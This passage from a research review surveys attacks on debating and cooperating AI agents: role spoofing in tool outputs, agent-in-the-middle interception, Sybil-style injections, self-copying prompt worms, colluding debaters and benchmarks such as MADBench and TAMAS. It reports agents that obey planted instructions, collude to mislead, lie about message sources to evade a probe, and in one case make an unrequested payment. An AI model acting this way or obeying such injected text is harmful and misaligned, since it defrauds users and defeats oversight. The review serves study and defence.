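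| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35% | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29% | 30% | 104% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66% | 43% | 66% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 62% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 45% | 96% |

The last column is the best measure of spoofing. Claude Opus 5 refused most of the malicious requests, about equally often whether they came from the real user or the fake one. The ratio above 100% is within the margin of error. In a second test, with requests closer to ordinary user tasks, the attack succeeded at least 98% of the time against five of the six models and 72.5% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

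These tests gave the attacker an advantage because the tools passed on every character of the injected text unchanged. AgentDojo's normal formatting alters some characters, and the attack then failed against Claude Opus 5, but GPT-5.4 still followed the fake user's instructions 87% as often as the real user's. With another common format, this rate was 84% for Opus 5 and 83% for GPT-5.4.

To find out which clues the models used, Edelman and colleagues asked them who had sent a piece of text. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely wrong when only the content was misleading, but imitation markers fooled it. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content.

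Qwen3.5-27B initially failed every test with either misleading content or markers that imitated its own format. Training it to ignore one of these clues fixed all the failures of that kind, but it still failed every test with the other.

The study covers tool outputs made to look like user messages, but not debaters' answers made to look that way. Debates could be even more exposed if the software pastes the other agents' answers into a user message, because the genuine user marker would then label those answers as the user's words. Even a model that follows the markers perfectly could not tell a peer's instruction from the user's.

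### Detecting role spoofing

The software that runs a model has access to the true source of each message. It can therefore detect spoofing if it can also determine which sender the model attributes each message to.

Edelman and colleagues first tried asking the model about the source of a message. This revealed every spoofed message in the basic test. When the attacker added an instruction to lie about the source, it caught none of the attacks on Gemma 4 31B and 25% of those on Qwen3.5-27B.

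A more reliable method uses a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. For each token, the probe estimates whether the model is treating the text as tool output. If the probe classifies text from a tool as something else, the software raises an alarm. The researchers trained the probe on conversations filled with random tokens so that it could not learn to recognise senders by their style.

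On both models, the probe could detect more than 99% of successful spoofing attempts without a false alarm. It also detected all the attacks that included an instruction to lie. The test used about 2,150 clean conversations, which is too few to rule out a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. An attacker who can repeatedly test messages against the probe might find ways around it.

The probe requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers using a model through a company's online service normally do not have. It also detects only spoofing. It would not flag a dishonest debater that openly speaks as itself, or a malicious instruction that the model correctly attributes to a tool but obeys anyway.

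### Responsibility in teams

Roles can also make a group safer. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied teams with no hostile members, in which every agent ran on the same Claude model. A project manager divided a programming task among eight coders who could not message one another. The researchers compared the team's program with one a single agent wrote for the same task.

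In one task, a program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 of them to meet the safety target. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost would be $1,445, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the cost limit.

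The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, 35 or 36 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1, and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a more capable model does not reliably make a safer team, and a small gap on one task does not guarantee a small gap on another.

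Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. Another model read the agents' records and noted whether anyone had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it missed sick patients, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than single agents. Across the five models, the gap averaged 24 points and shrank to 4 after the researchers controlled for these behaviours. Because they observed the behaviours rather than assigning them, this does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. On the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap.

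The researchers then tried to make the teams safer. Mutual review by specialists, fellow coders or the manager did not reliably help, even when the reviewers' instructions emphasised safety. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. The following changes had more effect, measured in percentage points gained over the ordinary team and averaged over the five models.

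| Change | Sepsis cases caught | News recommendations free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document from the manager | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any file, including other coders' work. On the sepsis task, naming a safety lead added 79 points for Mythos Preview but nothing for Opus 4.1. Agents did not test more often with the document, which probably just made their choices more cautious. That may be why it worked well with a safety lead.

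Because a safety lead has authority over the other agents, an attacker who gained control of it could change all of their work. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a team with a compromised lead. Their teams also divided up the work, so each coder saw mainly its own part of the problem. In an ordinary debate, every agent sees the whole question, which may make a danger easier to notice but does not establish which agent should act on it.

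In a third set of tasks, which was closer to a discussion, teams of 11 or 12 agents exchanged ideas for consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients such as predatory lenders. With Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored lower on ethics than a single agent's, but adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' scores above the single agent's. For most of the other models, the gap without an ethics lead was smaller. A Claude model graded the proposals against principles that Anthropic wrote for Claude, so other judges, or teams running on other companies' models, might not produce the same result.

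## Experiments with altered messages and spreading instructions

An attacker can disrupt a debate even if every agent starts out honest and has a harmless role. The attacker can change the messages an agent receives or plant an instruction in material it reads. The other agents then receive that agent's output, which they have no particular reason to distrust.

### Changing the messages one agent receives

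He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, tested an attack they call agent-in-the-middle. The attacker intercepts all messages sent to one agent, the victim. A separate language model reads them, checks how far its earlier instructions have advanced the attacker's goal, and writes new instructions for the victim. The attacker doesn't change the victim's model or system prompt, and the victim's replies reach the other agents unaltered.

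In the setting closest to a debate, three agents discussed a task freely and a judge model drew the answer from the whole discussion. The victim was the second agent to speak, and all the agents ran on GPT-4o. The attacker tried either to plant a behaviour or to make the system refuse to help at all. The planted behaviour on multiple-choice questions was to move the answer four letters along, so that B became F, and on programming tasks it was to add a function that lists the user's files. The table shows how often each attack succeeded in the AutoGen framework.

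| Task | Planted behaviour | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 44% | 95% |
| Physics questions | 51% | 89% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 96% | 87% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 92% | 88% |

The multiple-choice results provide little evidence about whether the agents came to believe wrong answers, because the agents could work out the right answer and then encode it. A simple check would also reject F, since the options end at D. The extra function is more worrying because the program still works, which is probably why the other agents accepted it.

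The results of the same test in the CAMEL framework are hard to interpret. For biology questions in a debate, the paper reports a success rate of 68% in its main results but 49% in two later comparisons, apparently because the figures for two structures were swapped.

The attack's success rate on the biology questions in AutoGen rose from 44% to 95% when the attacker intercepted messages to the third speaker instead of the second. The attack also worked better when the attacking model claimed more authority. It succeeded 14% of the time when it posed as a security-conscious colleague and 44% when it posed as a product manager announcing a compulsory rule. In a chain, where each agent hears only from the one before it and the last agent answers alone, the success rate was 93%.

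He and colleagues also attacked ChatDev, the simulated software company that Tian and colleagues had studied. Intercepting messages to the chief executive or the chief product officer never got the extra function into the program, while intercepting the programmer's messages succeeded in 60% to 69% of cases. Tian and colleagues had found the opposite order, but the two results are consistent if the stage of work matters more than rank. Agents in the early stages decide whether to accept a harmful request, but only those in the coding stage can add unwanted code.

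How realistic the attack is depends on where the agents run. If they all run inside one program, an attacker who can rewrite their messages has probably broken into that program already. When messages travel between organisations, web encryption protects them only as far as the next endpoint. *MIRROR* (2026) points out that third-party gateways legitimately decrypt the traffic they handle, so they can read and change it. A digital signature from the sending agent would expose the change, but according to *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), agents' messages typically lack this kind of authentication.

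GPT-4o dates from 2024. In further tests with three GPT models, stronger victim models resisted better and stronger attacker models succeeded more often, so it is unclear how well the attack would work if both sides used current models.

### One agent that poses as several

An attacker who cannot intercept messages may still be able to plant text in a web page or file that one agent reads. *MAD-Spear* (Cui and Du, 2025) used such a prompt injection against the standard debate. The injected agent ignores its peers and writes a reply formatted to look like replies from several agents, all supporting the same wrong answer with great confidence. The software passes this text on, and the other agents read it as the views of additional participants. This is a Sybil attack, in which one participant pretends to be many.

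Cui and Du measure a group's safety margin by subtracting the number of agents with wrong answers from the number with right ones. With three honest agents and one injected agent, the margin is 3 − 1 = 2. Adding two invented agents reduces it to 3 − 3 = 0, although the attacker still controls only one real agent.

Four agents, running on DeepSeek-R1-0528 and the older moonshot-v1-32k, debated for three rounds. The attack reduced accuracy from 100% to 27% on one set of arithmetic word problems with large numbers, and from 87% to 47% on questions about logical fallacies. The error rate averaged 57% over two of the arithmetic sets, compared with 7% under an earlier attack that tells an agent to keep repeating its last action. The agents also wrote about three times as much text, because they kept rechecking their answers against the false ones. A fourth round lowered accuracy further.

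These figures are rough. The scores in the main tests are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each set contained only 15 questions and that an accuracy of 27% means four right answers.

It is also unclear how much of the drop comes from conformity, the tendency to adopt an answer because peers hold it. The attacker targeted the agent running on DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model. Without any attack, groups of only moonshot agents averaged about 60% on the arithmetic problems, compared with 93% for mixed groups, so losing a strong agent may account for part of the damage. Losing a stronger agent cannot explain the drop from 94% to 78% on the logical fallacies, because every agent in that group ran on Qwen1.5-32B.

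The number of apparent agents probably doesn't fully explain the attack's success. The attack remained about as effective with one injected agent among six, although the five honest agents still outnumbered the injected agent and its two or three invented colleagues. Cui and Du think the honest agents stayed convinced because the injected agent described these colleagues as especially capable. However, they changed the number of apparent agents, the stated confidence and the claimed authority together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

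An attacker can realistically plant text where an agent will read it, since agents process web pages and job applications from strangers. The attacker must also reach the right agent and know how the software labels each reply. The label format is easy to find in an open-source system, but a developer could remove the disguise by stripping imitation labels from agents' replies. The models date from early 2024 to May 2025. The reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, gave more weight to its own first answer and followed the false majority less readily than the conventional models did.

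### Instructions that copy themselves

In *MAD-Spear*, the agent that reads the instruction passes on only the wrong answer. A self-copying instruction also makes the agent repeat the instruction in its output, so the next agent to read that output can spread it too. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) traces this line of research to Morris II, a worm demonstrated in 2024 that spread through AI applications such as email assistants.

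*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) extended the idea of self-copying instructions to groups of agents. In its tests, one agent read an email, PDF or web page containing the instruction and passed its work to others, such as a summariser, an editor and a writer. The instruction made each agent abandon its task, carry out an order suited to its tools and copy the whole instruction for the next agent. It could also carry a shared note from agent to agent. In the data theft test, a database agent added private records to this note and a programming agent wrote code to send them out.

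Self-copying mattered most when agents saw only part of the conversation. An ordinary injected instruction rarely got past the second agent, while a self-copying one could continue to later agents. The self-copying version's success rate was still about 20% lower than when all agents shared the full history, because the spread ended if a single agent failed to copy the text. With a shared history, every later agent could read the original instruction. In that setting, the ordinary instruction did slightly better at data theft in larger groups, perhaps because copying a long text gave agents more chances to make mistakes.

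Attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o is the stronger model. An agent needs some skill to copy the instruction accurately and pass it on. When attacks failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored the instruction, whereas GPT-3.5 had more often miscopied it or done nothing useful.

These tests assume a realistic level of access, since the attacker only has to get one agent to read a document. Both models are now very old. The more recent *AgentWorm* (2026) tested a self-copying attack with five models in a widely used agent framework. The attack succeeded 63% of the time overall and spread over several hops. Running the agents in the framework's own sandbox, which isolates them from the rest of the system, stopped the infection completely, but few of the publicly indexed installations had turned the sandbox on.

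### When the spread grows and when it stops

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used an image instead of text. Their agents chatted in random pairs, with one agent picking an image from its memory and sending it to the other with a question about it. The researchers altered an image so that agents would nearly always pick it and would produce harmful text when they saw it.

If c is the share of agents carrying the image, it changes from one round to the next as follows:

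c(t+1) = c(t) + βc(t)[1 − c(t)]/2 − γc(t)

Here β is the chance that a carrier passes on the infection when it asks the question, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. The 2 appears because only half of the agents ask questions.

While carriers are rare, almost all their partners are uninfected, so the number of carriers grows by a factor of about 1 + β/2 − γ per round. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, this factor is 1.3. At that rate, one carrier becomes a thousand after about 26 rounds and a million after about 53, so a population of a million takes only about twice as long to infect as a population of a thousand. Growth slows as uninfected partners run out, and the infected share of the population settles at 1 − 2γ/β, or 75%.

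The spread dies out if β is no more than 2γ. With β = 0.8, this means each carrier must have at least a 40% chance of losing the image in each round. Epidemiologists express the same condition through the reproduction number, the average number of others that each carrier infects. In this model, a carrier infects β/2 others per round and lasts 1/γ rounds on average, so the reproduction number is β/(2γ). An outbreak grows only if this number exceeds 1.

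In simulations with 256 agents, one infected agent was enough to spread the infection to most of the others. In the more varied conversations, between 81% and 87% of agents were producing the harmful text by the 16th round and about 98% by the 24th. Shortening each agent's memory from ten images to two made agents lose the infecting image sooner. In one set of runs, this reduced the share of infected agents at the 16th round from 78% to 54%, but the share still passed 90% by the 24th.

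To reduce computation, Gu and colleagues started their million-agent simulation with the image in 1,024 agents. The experiment therefore does not match the paper's best-known claim, that one image in one agent can infect a million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. Even with β = 1 and no recovery, the number of carriers grows by at most half per round on average, so one carrier would become fewer than 290,000 after 31 rounds.

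To craft the image, the attacker also needs access to the internals of the agents' model and of the software that retrieves images, which is realistic only for openly available models. The agents ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small model from 2023. They passed the image on unchanged, whereas a text instruction has to survive being rewritten by each agent.

Infectious text can also stop spreading because agents don't recall it. Lee and Tiwari simulated a town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in pairs and recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score from the model. The model normally rated the infectious text about 2 out of 10, and the infection disappeared after a few turns. When the text was also written to make the model rate it 10, the infection reached all 10 agents in an average of 4.7 turns and all 50 in about 11. The researchers began this simulation by overwriting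 one agent's system prompt, which requires much more access than sending a document.

Averages can hide how uneven an outbreak is. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), 43% of the agents infected early never infected another agent, while the most infectious fifth caused 62% of further infections. An outbreak with a reproduction number above 1 can therefore die out if the first carriers happen to be poorly placed to spread it. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that operators must estimate the outbreak threshold for each system, because repeated contacts, shared weaknesses and safety rules all shift it.

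These thresholds matter less in an ordinary debate, which is too small for a long outbreak but can be compromised without one. If five agents read all of each other's answers, one carrier exposes the other four at once. If each of the four has a 30% chance of infection, the probability that at least one becomes a carrier in the first round is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%.

### Attacks through limited channels

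*Agents Under Siege* (Khan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) studied attacks on networks in which each connection carried a limited amount of text, messages arrived with varying delays, and safety filters covered only some of the connections. The attacker entered through one agent and tried to jailbreak another that was not accessible from outside.

The attack splits the text into pieces and treats the network like a system of pipes. A standard algorithm finds the routes that carry the most text with the least risk of meeting a filter. Since the pieces may arrive in any order, the researchers optimised them for average performance across all possible orders, of which there are six for three pieces and 120 for five.

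On the JailbreakBench collection of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 73% of the time against Llama-2-7B, 81% against Mistral-7B and 46% against Llama-3.1-8B. Plain requests never succeeded against these models. An established method that optimises a single piece of text succeeded 2%, 32% and 0% of the time, respectively.

This attacker knows the target model's design, part of the network, the capacity of its connections and roughly where the filters are. Few outsiders would know all this. The agents also forward every input to their neighbours, whereas debating agents write their own answers and would probably break up the optimised text. All the targets were small open models released between 2023 and early 2025. The study gives good reason not to rely on message limits and patchy filters, but its success rates do not apply to debates.

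### How an ordinary error comes to be taken as agreed

A false claim can spread without an attacker if agents build on one another's mistakes. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this much like an infection, except that an agent may hear the claim from several peers at once. If each peer that repeats the claim has a probability β of convincing the agent, k such peers convince it with probability 1 − (1 − β)ᵏ. With β = 0.3, one peer succeeds 30% of the time and three peers succeed 66% of the time, even if all three got the claim from the same source. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes the same danger, in which agents treat agreement as evidence that a claim is correct.

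In the model, a rare error becomes more common if βρ > δ, where δ is the rate at which agents drop the error and ρ, the spectral radius, measures how strongly the network feeds messages back to its members. For five agents, ρ is 4 if everyone reads everyone and 2 if the agents exchange messages only with one central agent. With β = 0.1, a rare error becomes more common when everyone reads everyone unless agents have at least a 40% chance of dropping it each round.

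The condition fails for a one-way chain. No message returns to an earlier agent, so ρ is 0 and the condition predicts that errors will fade. But an error only has to pass once from each agent to the next to reach the end, and in the experiments, chains were among the systems where the error spread to every agent.

Those experiments covered six frameworks with three or four agents each, often including a reviewer. Xie and colleagues planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source and counted the agents that relied on it. Every agent did so in five frameworks, and an average of 89% did in the sixth. In the two star-shaped frameworks, every agent relied on the notice when it started at the hub, but only 10% or 16% did when it started at a leaf.

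The researchers put the planted notice in an agent's system prompt, which agents are trained to trust, so it was not quite an ordinary error. In a second, more informative test, they inserted one false claim as a normal message and checked whether it affected the finished work. When stated plainly, the claim succeeded in fewer than 12% of runs in all but one combination of framework and task. When presented as company policy, it succeeded in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks and 32% to 52% in the sixth, CrewAI. Presenting it as an urgent security matter worked almost as well.

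Most plain errors therefore did not spread, and the claims that did spread sounded official. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) likewise treats errors passed along a chain as able to shrink or disappear as well as grow.

Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to correct as work builds on them. As evidence, they report that a correction at step two came after an average of 1.0 contaminated rounds, while a correction at step six came after 3.9. These averages measure how much work may need redoing, but not whether agents resist the correction.

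In the second test, an attacker only has to get one message or document into the workflow. The study does not name the model behind the agents, so it is hard to judge how a current model would compare.

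## Benchmarks of attacks on debating and cooperating agents

The attack experiments described so far used different models, tasks and measures of success, so their results are hard to compare. A benchmark runs many attacks on the same system and scores them the same way. Liu and colleagues built MADBench to do this for debate. They also ran the same attacks on a single agent to see whether debate makes an attack weaker or stronger.

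### How MADBench works

The standard system has five equal agents and an orchestrator, all running on GPT-4o. The agents give reasons and evidence with their answers and hold a standard debate with one revision. The orchestrator then decides the result, without a vote. The agents can look things up, but only the orchestrator can change files, send emails or make payments.

The benchmark has 356 tasks: 100 factual questions, 100 reasoning questions, 100 harmful requests, and 56 office, travel and banking tasks from AgentDojo. Combined with the attacks, they produce 3,958 test cases. The attacks fall into six families:

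- an instruction added to the user's task;
- an instruction hidden in a file or another resource that the agents read;
- false documents in the searchable databases that agents consult, by default in three of the five agents' copies;
- an instruction hidden in the description of a tool;
- one or more compromised debaters;
- a compromised orchestrator.

The attack success rate for answers is the share of questions that the system gets right without the attack and wrong with it. A separate rate gives the share of runs with any unauthorised read or write.

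For the first four families, Liu and colleagues calculate an amplification factor:

amplification factor = attack's effect on the debate / attack's effect on a single agent

False documents overturned 60.4% of the debate's correct answers to factual questions and about 82% of the single agent's. The factor, which is the debate's rate divided by the single agent's, is about 0.74, so the attack did less damage to the debate. A factor above one would mean that debate made the attack worse.

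### Wrong answers and unauthorised actions

Debate mostly weakened attacks on answers. The factor was 0.74 for false documents and 0.87 for hidden instructions in tool descriptions. It was 0.88 for harmful requests, but that figure is based on only one or two successful cases in debate, and Qi and colleagues had found that debates with assigned roles strengthened such attacks.

The debate had an advantage in the comparison for false documents because the single agent's only database contained them, while two of the five debaters had clean copies. In one case, three agents read forged reports that John Clarke had won the 2022 Nobel Prize in Physics, and the other two found the real coverage of John Clauser. No agent changed its answer, and the orchestrator chose Clauser because the reports for Clarke had no reliable source. The single agent answered Clarke. With a second, clean database, it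 might have done as well as the debate.

When instructions were hidden in files, however, debate made the attack worse in 11 of 12 comparisons on the office, travel and banking tasks. The table gives the amplification factors, where "cost" means the amount of text processed relative to a run without the attack.

| Aim of the hidden instruction | Wrong result | Unauthorised action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
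| Wrong result | 1.05 | 1.75 | 1.29 |
| Higher cost | 1.60 | 3.00 | 1.47 |
| Unauthorised read | 3.09 | 1.93 | 1.03 |
| Unauthorised write | 1.07 | 1.22 | 0.72 |

Some of these factors are based on very few tasks. For example, the 1.07 in the last row comes from a rate of 4.9% in debate, which is consistent with two tasks out of 41.

The number of agents could also explain part of the increase. When the hidden instruction was to read a file without authorisation, 96% of debates and about 50% of single-agent runs included an unauthorised action. If five agents each had an independent 50% chance of obeying, at least one would do so 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), even if they never exchanged a message. The agents were not independent, but the 1.93-fold increase does not by itself show that discussion spread the instruction.

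On factual questions, attacks that targeted only the answer or the cost still led to unauthorised actions in 29% to 40% of debates. The single agent took no unauthorised actions, so the amplification factor is infinite. But in two published transcripts of debates with compromised agents, the unauthorised write was an unrequested file in which the orchestrator had saved its own analysis or answer, and the attacker gained nothing from it. The rate counts such files, including any that the system would have created without an attack, so it probably exaggerates the harm on these questions.

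### An unauthorised payment

One banking case shows how discussion can turn a minor breach into a serious one. The user asked the system to read a file about a change of address and update the account. An attacker had added an instruction to that file for agents to read a second file, an ordinary bill for 98.70 with payment details. The attacker did not ask for a payment.

At first, two of the five agents recommended paying the bill, one called it unrelated, one thought it might be relevant, and one wanted only to update the address. After reading one another's responses, all five recommended updating the address and paying the bill. The agent that had wanted only the address change now called both "essential updates". The orchestrator transferred the money and said the user's task had required it.

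The single agent read the same two files, updated the address and stopped, so the debate had no additional evidence that the user wanted to pay. Two agents misinterpreted a bill, and the other three adopted their interpretation. The division of labour may also have contributed. The debaters only had to recommend a payment, and the orchestrator received five matching recommendations, at least one with the transfer details already filled in.

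This is a single case, and the agents' responses vary from run to run, so it does not show how often debating agents would make such a payment. The request to pay came from a genuine bill, so a safeguard that looks only for malicious payment instructions could miss this kind of failure.

### Colluding debaters

Liu and colleagues also told some of the five debaters to mislead the group. In one version, these agents colluded on a single wrong answer, and in another, each chose its own. In a third version, three agents equivocated.

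| Compromised agents | Correct answers overturned: colluding | Correct answers overturned: independent | Honest agents that switched from right to wrong: colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of five | 14.8% | 7.5% | 2.1% |
| Two of five | 17.0% | 11.3% | 0.8% |
| Three of five | 28.3% | 11.3% | 3.3% |

Three equivocating agents overturned only 5.7% of the correct answers, perhaps because they spread their support over several wrong ones. Extra rounds of debate made little difference to collusion, with three colluders overturning 27% of the correct answers after two rounds and 33% after three.

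The first row also indicates how uncertain the results are. A lone compromised agent has nobody to collude with, so the two versions should have had similar results, but one overturned about twice as many answers as the other. The difference is only about four questions and could come from chance or the wording of the agents' instructions. The larger gap with three compromised agents is better evidence that collusion helps an attacker.

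Even with three colluders, only 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one. The attack worked mainly by influencing the orchestrator. In one debate about the highest-grossing film, the two honest agents first answered *Avatar*, while the three colluders insisted on *Avengers: Endgame*. The honest agents never accepted that answer, but after the debate they called the evidence inconclusive or ambiguous. The orchestrator chose *Endgame* because, it said, the other three agents agreed on it.

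The switching rate may understate the colluders' influence if it does not count such shifts to uncertainty. The 3.26% rate is consistent with three honest agents out of 92 switching, so counting a few more could change it considerably.

### Why a deciding model differs from a vote

Three colluders out of five would win every majority vote if they kept to their wrong answer. With an orchestrator, they overturned 28.3% of the correct answers. In 2024, Amayuelas and colleagues had found losses of 10 to almost 40 percentage points with one adversary, but in groups of three that decided by vote.

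*The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that no rule can avoid this weakness if it uses only the final answers and treats all agents and all answers alike. Suppose three agents answer A and two answer B. Either two compromised agents are pushing B and A is right, or three are pushing A and B is right. The answers are the same in both cases, so the rule must choose A equally often in both. If it chooses A more than half the time to resist a dishonest minority, it will choose the correct answer, B, less than half the time when the majority is dishonest.

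In the accompanying experiments, the accuracy of a majority vote could fall sharply once most of the agents were compromised. On school mathematics problems, five agents running on Llama 3.3 70B got 96% right when two of them had a hint in their instructions favouring the same wrong answer, but only 19% when three did. With Llama 4 Scout, accuracy fell only from 98% to 81%, because the compromised agents often ignored the hint. Across all the models and tasks, a round of debate before the vote raised accuracy by an average of 4 points when a majority of agents was compromised and lowered it by 5 when a minority was.

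A model that reads the agents' reasons can tell the two cases apart if one side has better evidence. This happened in the Clauser case, and again in a debate where three independent attackers all named *Titanic* as the highest-grossing film. The orchestrator rejected their answer because it relied on fabricated sources and adjusted figures. But a language model may not weigh the evidence every time, and in the *Endgame* case it followed the majority.

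A deciding model can also do worse than a vote if it cannot check what it reads. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested a system in which three agents write responses, three more build on them, and a final model answers the question. The questions were about a long text. Each agent saw only part of it, and the final model saw none. Accuracy was 92.8% when all the agents were honest. A single deceptive agent in the second group lowered it to 44.3%, close to the 37.9% that the final model achieved alone.

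That was the worst case Wolf and colleagues found. The honest agents had an unusual advantage because they knew the right answers. When every agent except the final model could read the whole text, a final model with 70 billion parameters resisted deception better than one with 8 billion, but one with 405 billion was only slightly better than the 70-billion model.

MADBench's collusion results therefore apply to systems with a deciding model, which are less common in the research than systems that vote. In the survey by Motger and colleagues, 46.4% of systems used a majority vote and 13.4% had a judge that evaluated the arguments.

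### Newer models and a compromised orchestrator

Liu and colleagues repeated the test with three colluders using GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra for both the agents and the orchestrator.

| Model | Correct answers overturned | Questions this fits | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.3% | 15 of 53 | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 6.9% | 4 of 58 | 12% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.3% | 2 of 61 | 7% |

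Each system answered 100 questions, but the success rate includes only those it answered correctly without an attack, which leaves fewer than 70. With so few questions, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 18% to 42% for GPT-4o, 3% to 16% for GPT-5 and 1% to 11% for GPT-6 Astra. The improvement over GPT-4o is clear, but the difference between the two newer models could easily be due to chance.

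The rate for GPT-6 Astra may not reflect any successful persuasion. When the three compromised GPT-4o agents were trying to cause something other than a wrong answer, such as higher cost, 1.9% to 3.8% of the correct answers still became wrong. Some answers probably change from one run to the next whatever the attacker does.

The same model also played the attackers, so a newer model may have been less likely to lie as well as better at judging, and the test cannot separate these effects. The test's attackers also only followed instructions, whereas Ju and colleagues trained their insider to persuade a group.

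*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 1,356 cases and covers six multi-agent systems, including a standard debate, with one malicious agent in each. It did not find that stronger models were safer, as GPT-4o-mini resisted the attacks better overall than the larger GPT-4o. However, it tested only these two models and the small Qwen2.5-7B, so the result does not contradict the improvement in GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra.

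An and colleagues also found that success depended on the task. In debates among GPT-4o-mini agents, attempts to make the system do something the user had not asked for succeeded in 17% of mathematics cases, 25% of science and medical cases, and 100% of programming cases. The programming rate is probably so high because a program can still work with extra code in it, as in the attacks that He and colleagues tested. The attack also succeeded in 95% of programming cases against a system whose agents work separately before it combines their answers, so it apparently did not need a discussion.

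In MADBench's debate, a compromised orchestrator caused wrong answers and unauthorised actions in 100% of runs and increased the amount of text processed by 81%. This is unsurprising because an orchestrator can ignore the debaters, and the result is best read as an upper limit for the other attacks.

### Teams that divide up the work

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that cooperate without debating. The benchmark, published at the ACL computational linguistics conference in July 2026, has a team of four specialist agents for each of five fields: education, law, finance, healthcare and news. The legal team, for example, has agents for research, case analysis, drafting and compliance. The benchmark includes 300 attack cases, ten for each of six attacks in each field, and 100 harmless tasks.

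The researchers used the AutoGen framework to run ten models in three team structures. In the first, an orchestrator plans the work and assigns each step. In the second, the agents take turns in a fixed order. In the third, each agent chooses who goes next. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the ten models.

| Attack | Orchestrator | Fixed turns | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction in the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
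| False claim that an authority approved a request | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Malicious instruction in a tool's output | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One agent giving false or useless output | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Two agents contradicting each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Two agents colluding | 4% | 13% | 3% |

The structure mattered most when the malicious instruction was in a tool's output. An orchestrator that tracks a plan may be less likely to assign a step that does not belong in it. But a low success rate can also mean that a team was too disorganised to carry out the attack. With an orchestrator, teams refused fewer than 4% of these instructions, and most of the other attacks failed without a refusal.

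The harmless tasks help to show whether a team is safe or merely incompetent. An orchestrator made GPT-4o teams both more useful and safer. They made 79% of the tool calls these tasks required, compared with 49% with fixed turns, and the attack through a tool's output succeeded 8% of the time, compared with 50%. The five open models generally did worse on harmless tasks with an orchestrator than with fixed turns, so some of their apparent safety may be incompetence.

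The figures for collusion understate the danger because they count only cases in which both agents carried out their part. At least one did so in 22% of cases with an orchestrator or handoffs and 34% with fixed turns. These figures contain an error somewhere, since Llama-3.1-8B teams with fixed turns are reported to have had both colluders succeed in 34% of cases but at least one in only 20%, and the second number can't be lower than the first.

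Kavathekar and colleagues also tried an agent that relied only on persuading the others, but it failed with every model and in every field and structure. Persuasive agents have done much better in debates, where they only need to change an answer. In these teams, the other agents had specialised jobs, and the attacker had to get them to take a harmful action. Even so, one agent noted that a request to delete all quiz records might be malicious and then deleted them.

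The researchers also tested seven of the models in another framework, CrewAI, and report that it was safer. Its average safety score was 37 out of 100 with an orchestrator and 36 with a fixed sequence. Much of the difference comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which refused far more often in CrewAI. Without that model, the average score with an orchestrator is about 30 in CrewAI and 31 in AutoGen.

Unlike MADBench, TAMAS does not compare the teams with a single agent, so its high success rates show that these teams were easy to attack, but not that cooperation made them easier to attack. The models TAMAS tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the MADBench results for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that newer models might do considerably better.

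## Measurements of why agents adopt a peer's answer

Many of the attacks described so far work only if honest agents change their answers. As in the example of the coat, we can't tell why an agent changed its answer just from seeing that it did. Researchers have tried to separate the possible causes by changing one part of what an agent reads at a time and, with open models, by intervening in the model's computation.

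### Changes that happen without a peer

Agents often change their answers without any input from other agents. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave five GPT-4o agents 4,900 multiple-choice questions and examined 1,040 on which the agents disagreed. When each agent reconsidered these questions alone, 37% of the answers changed. Of the answers that didn't change, 29% switched to a peer's answer when the agent could see its peers' answers.

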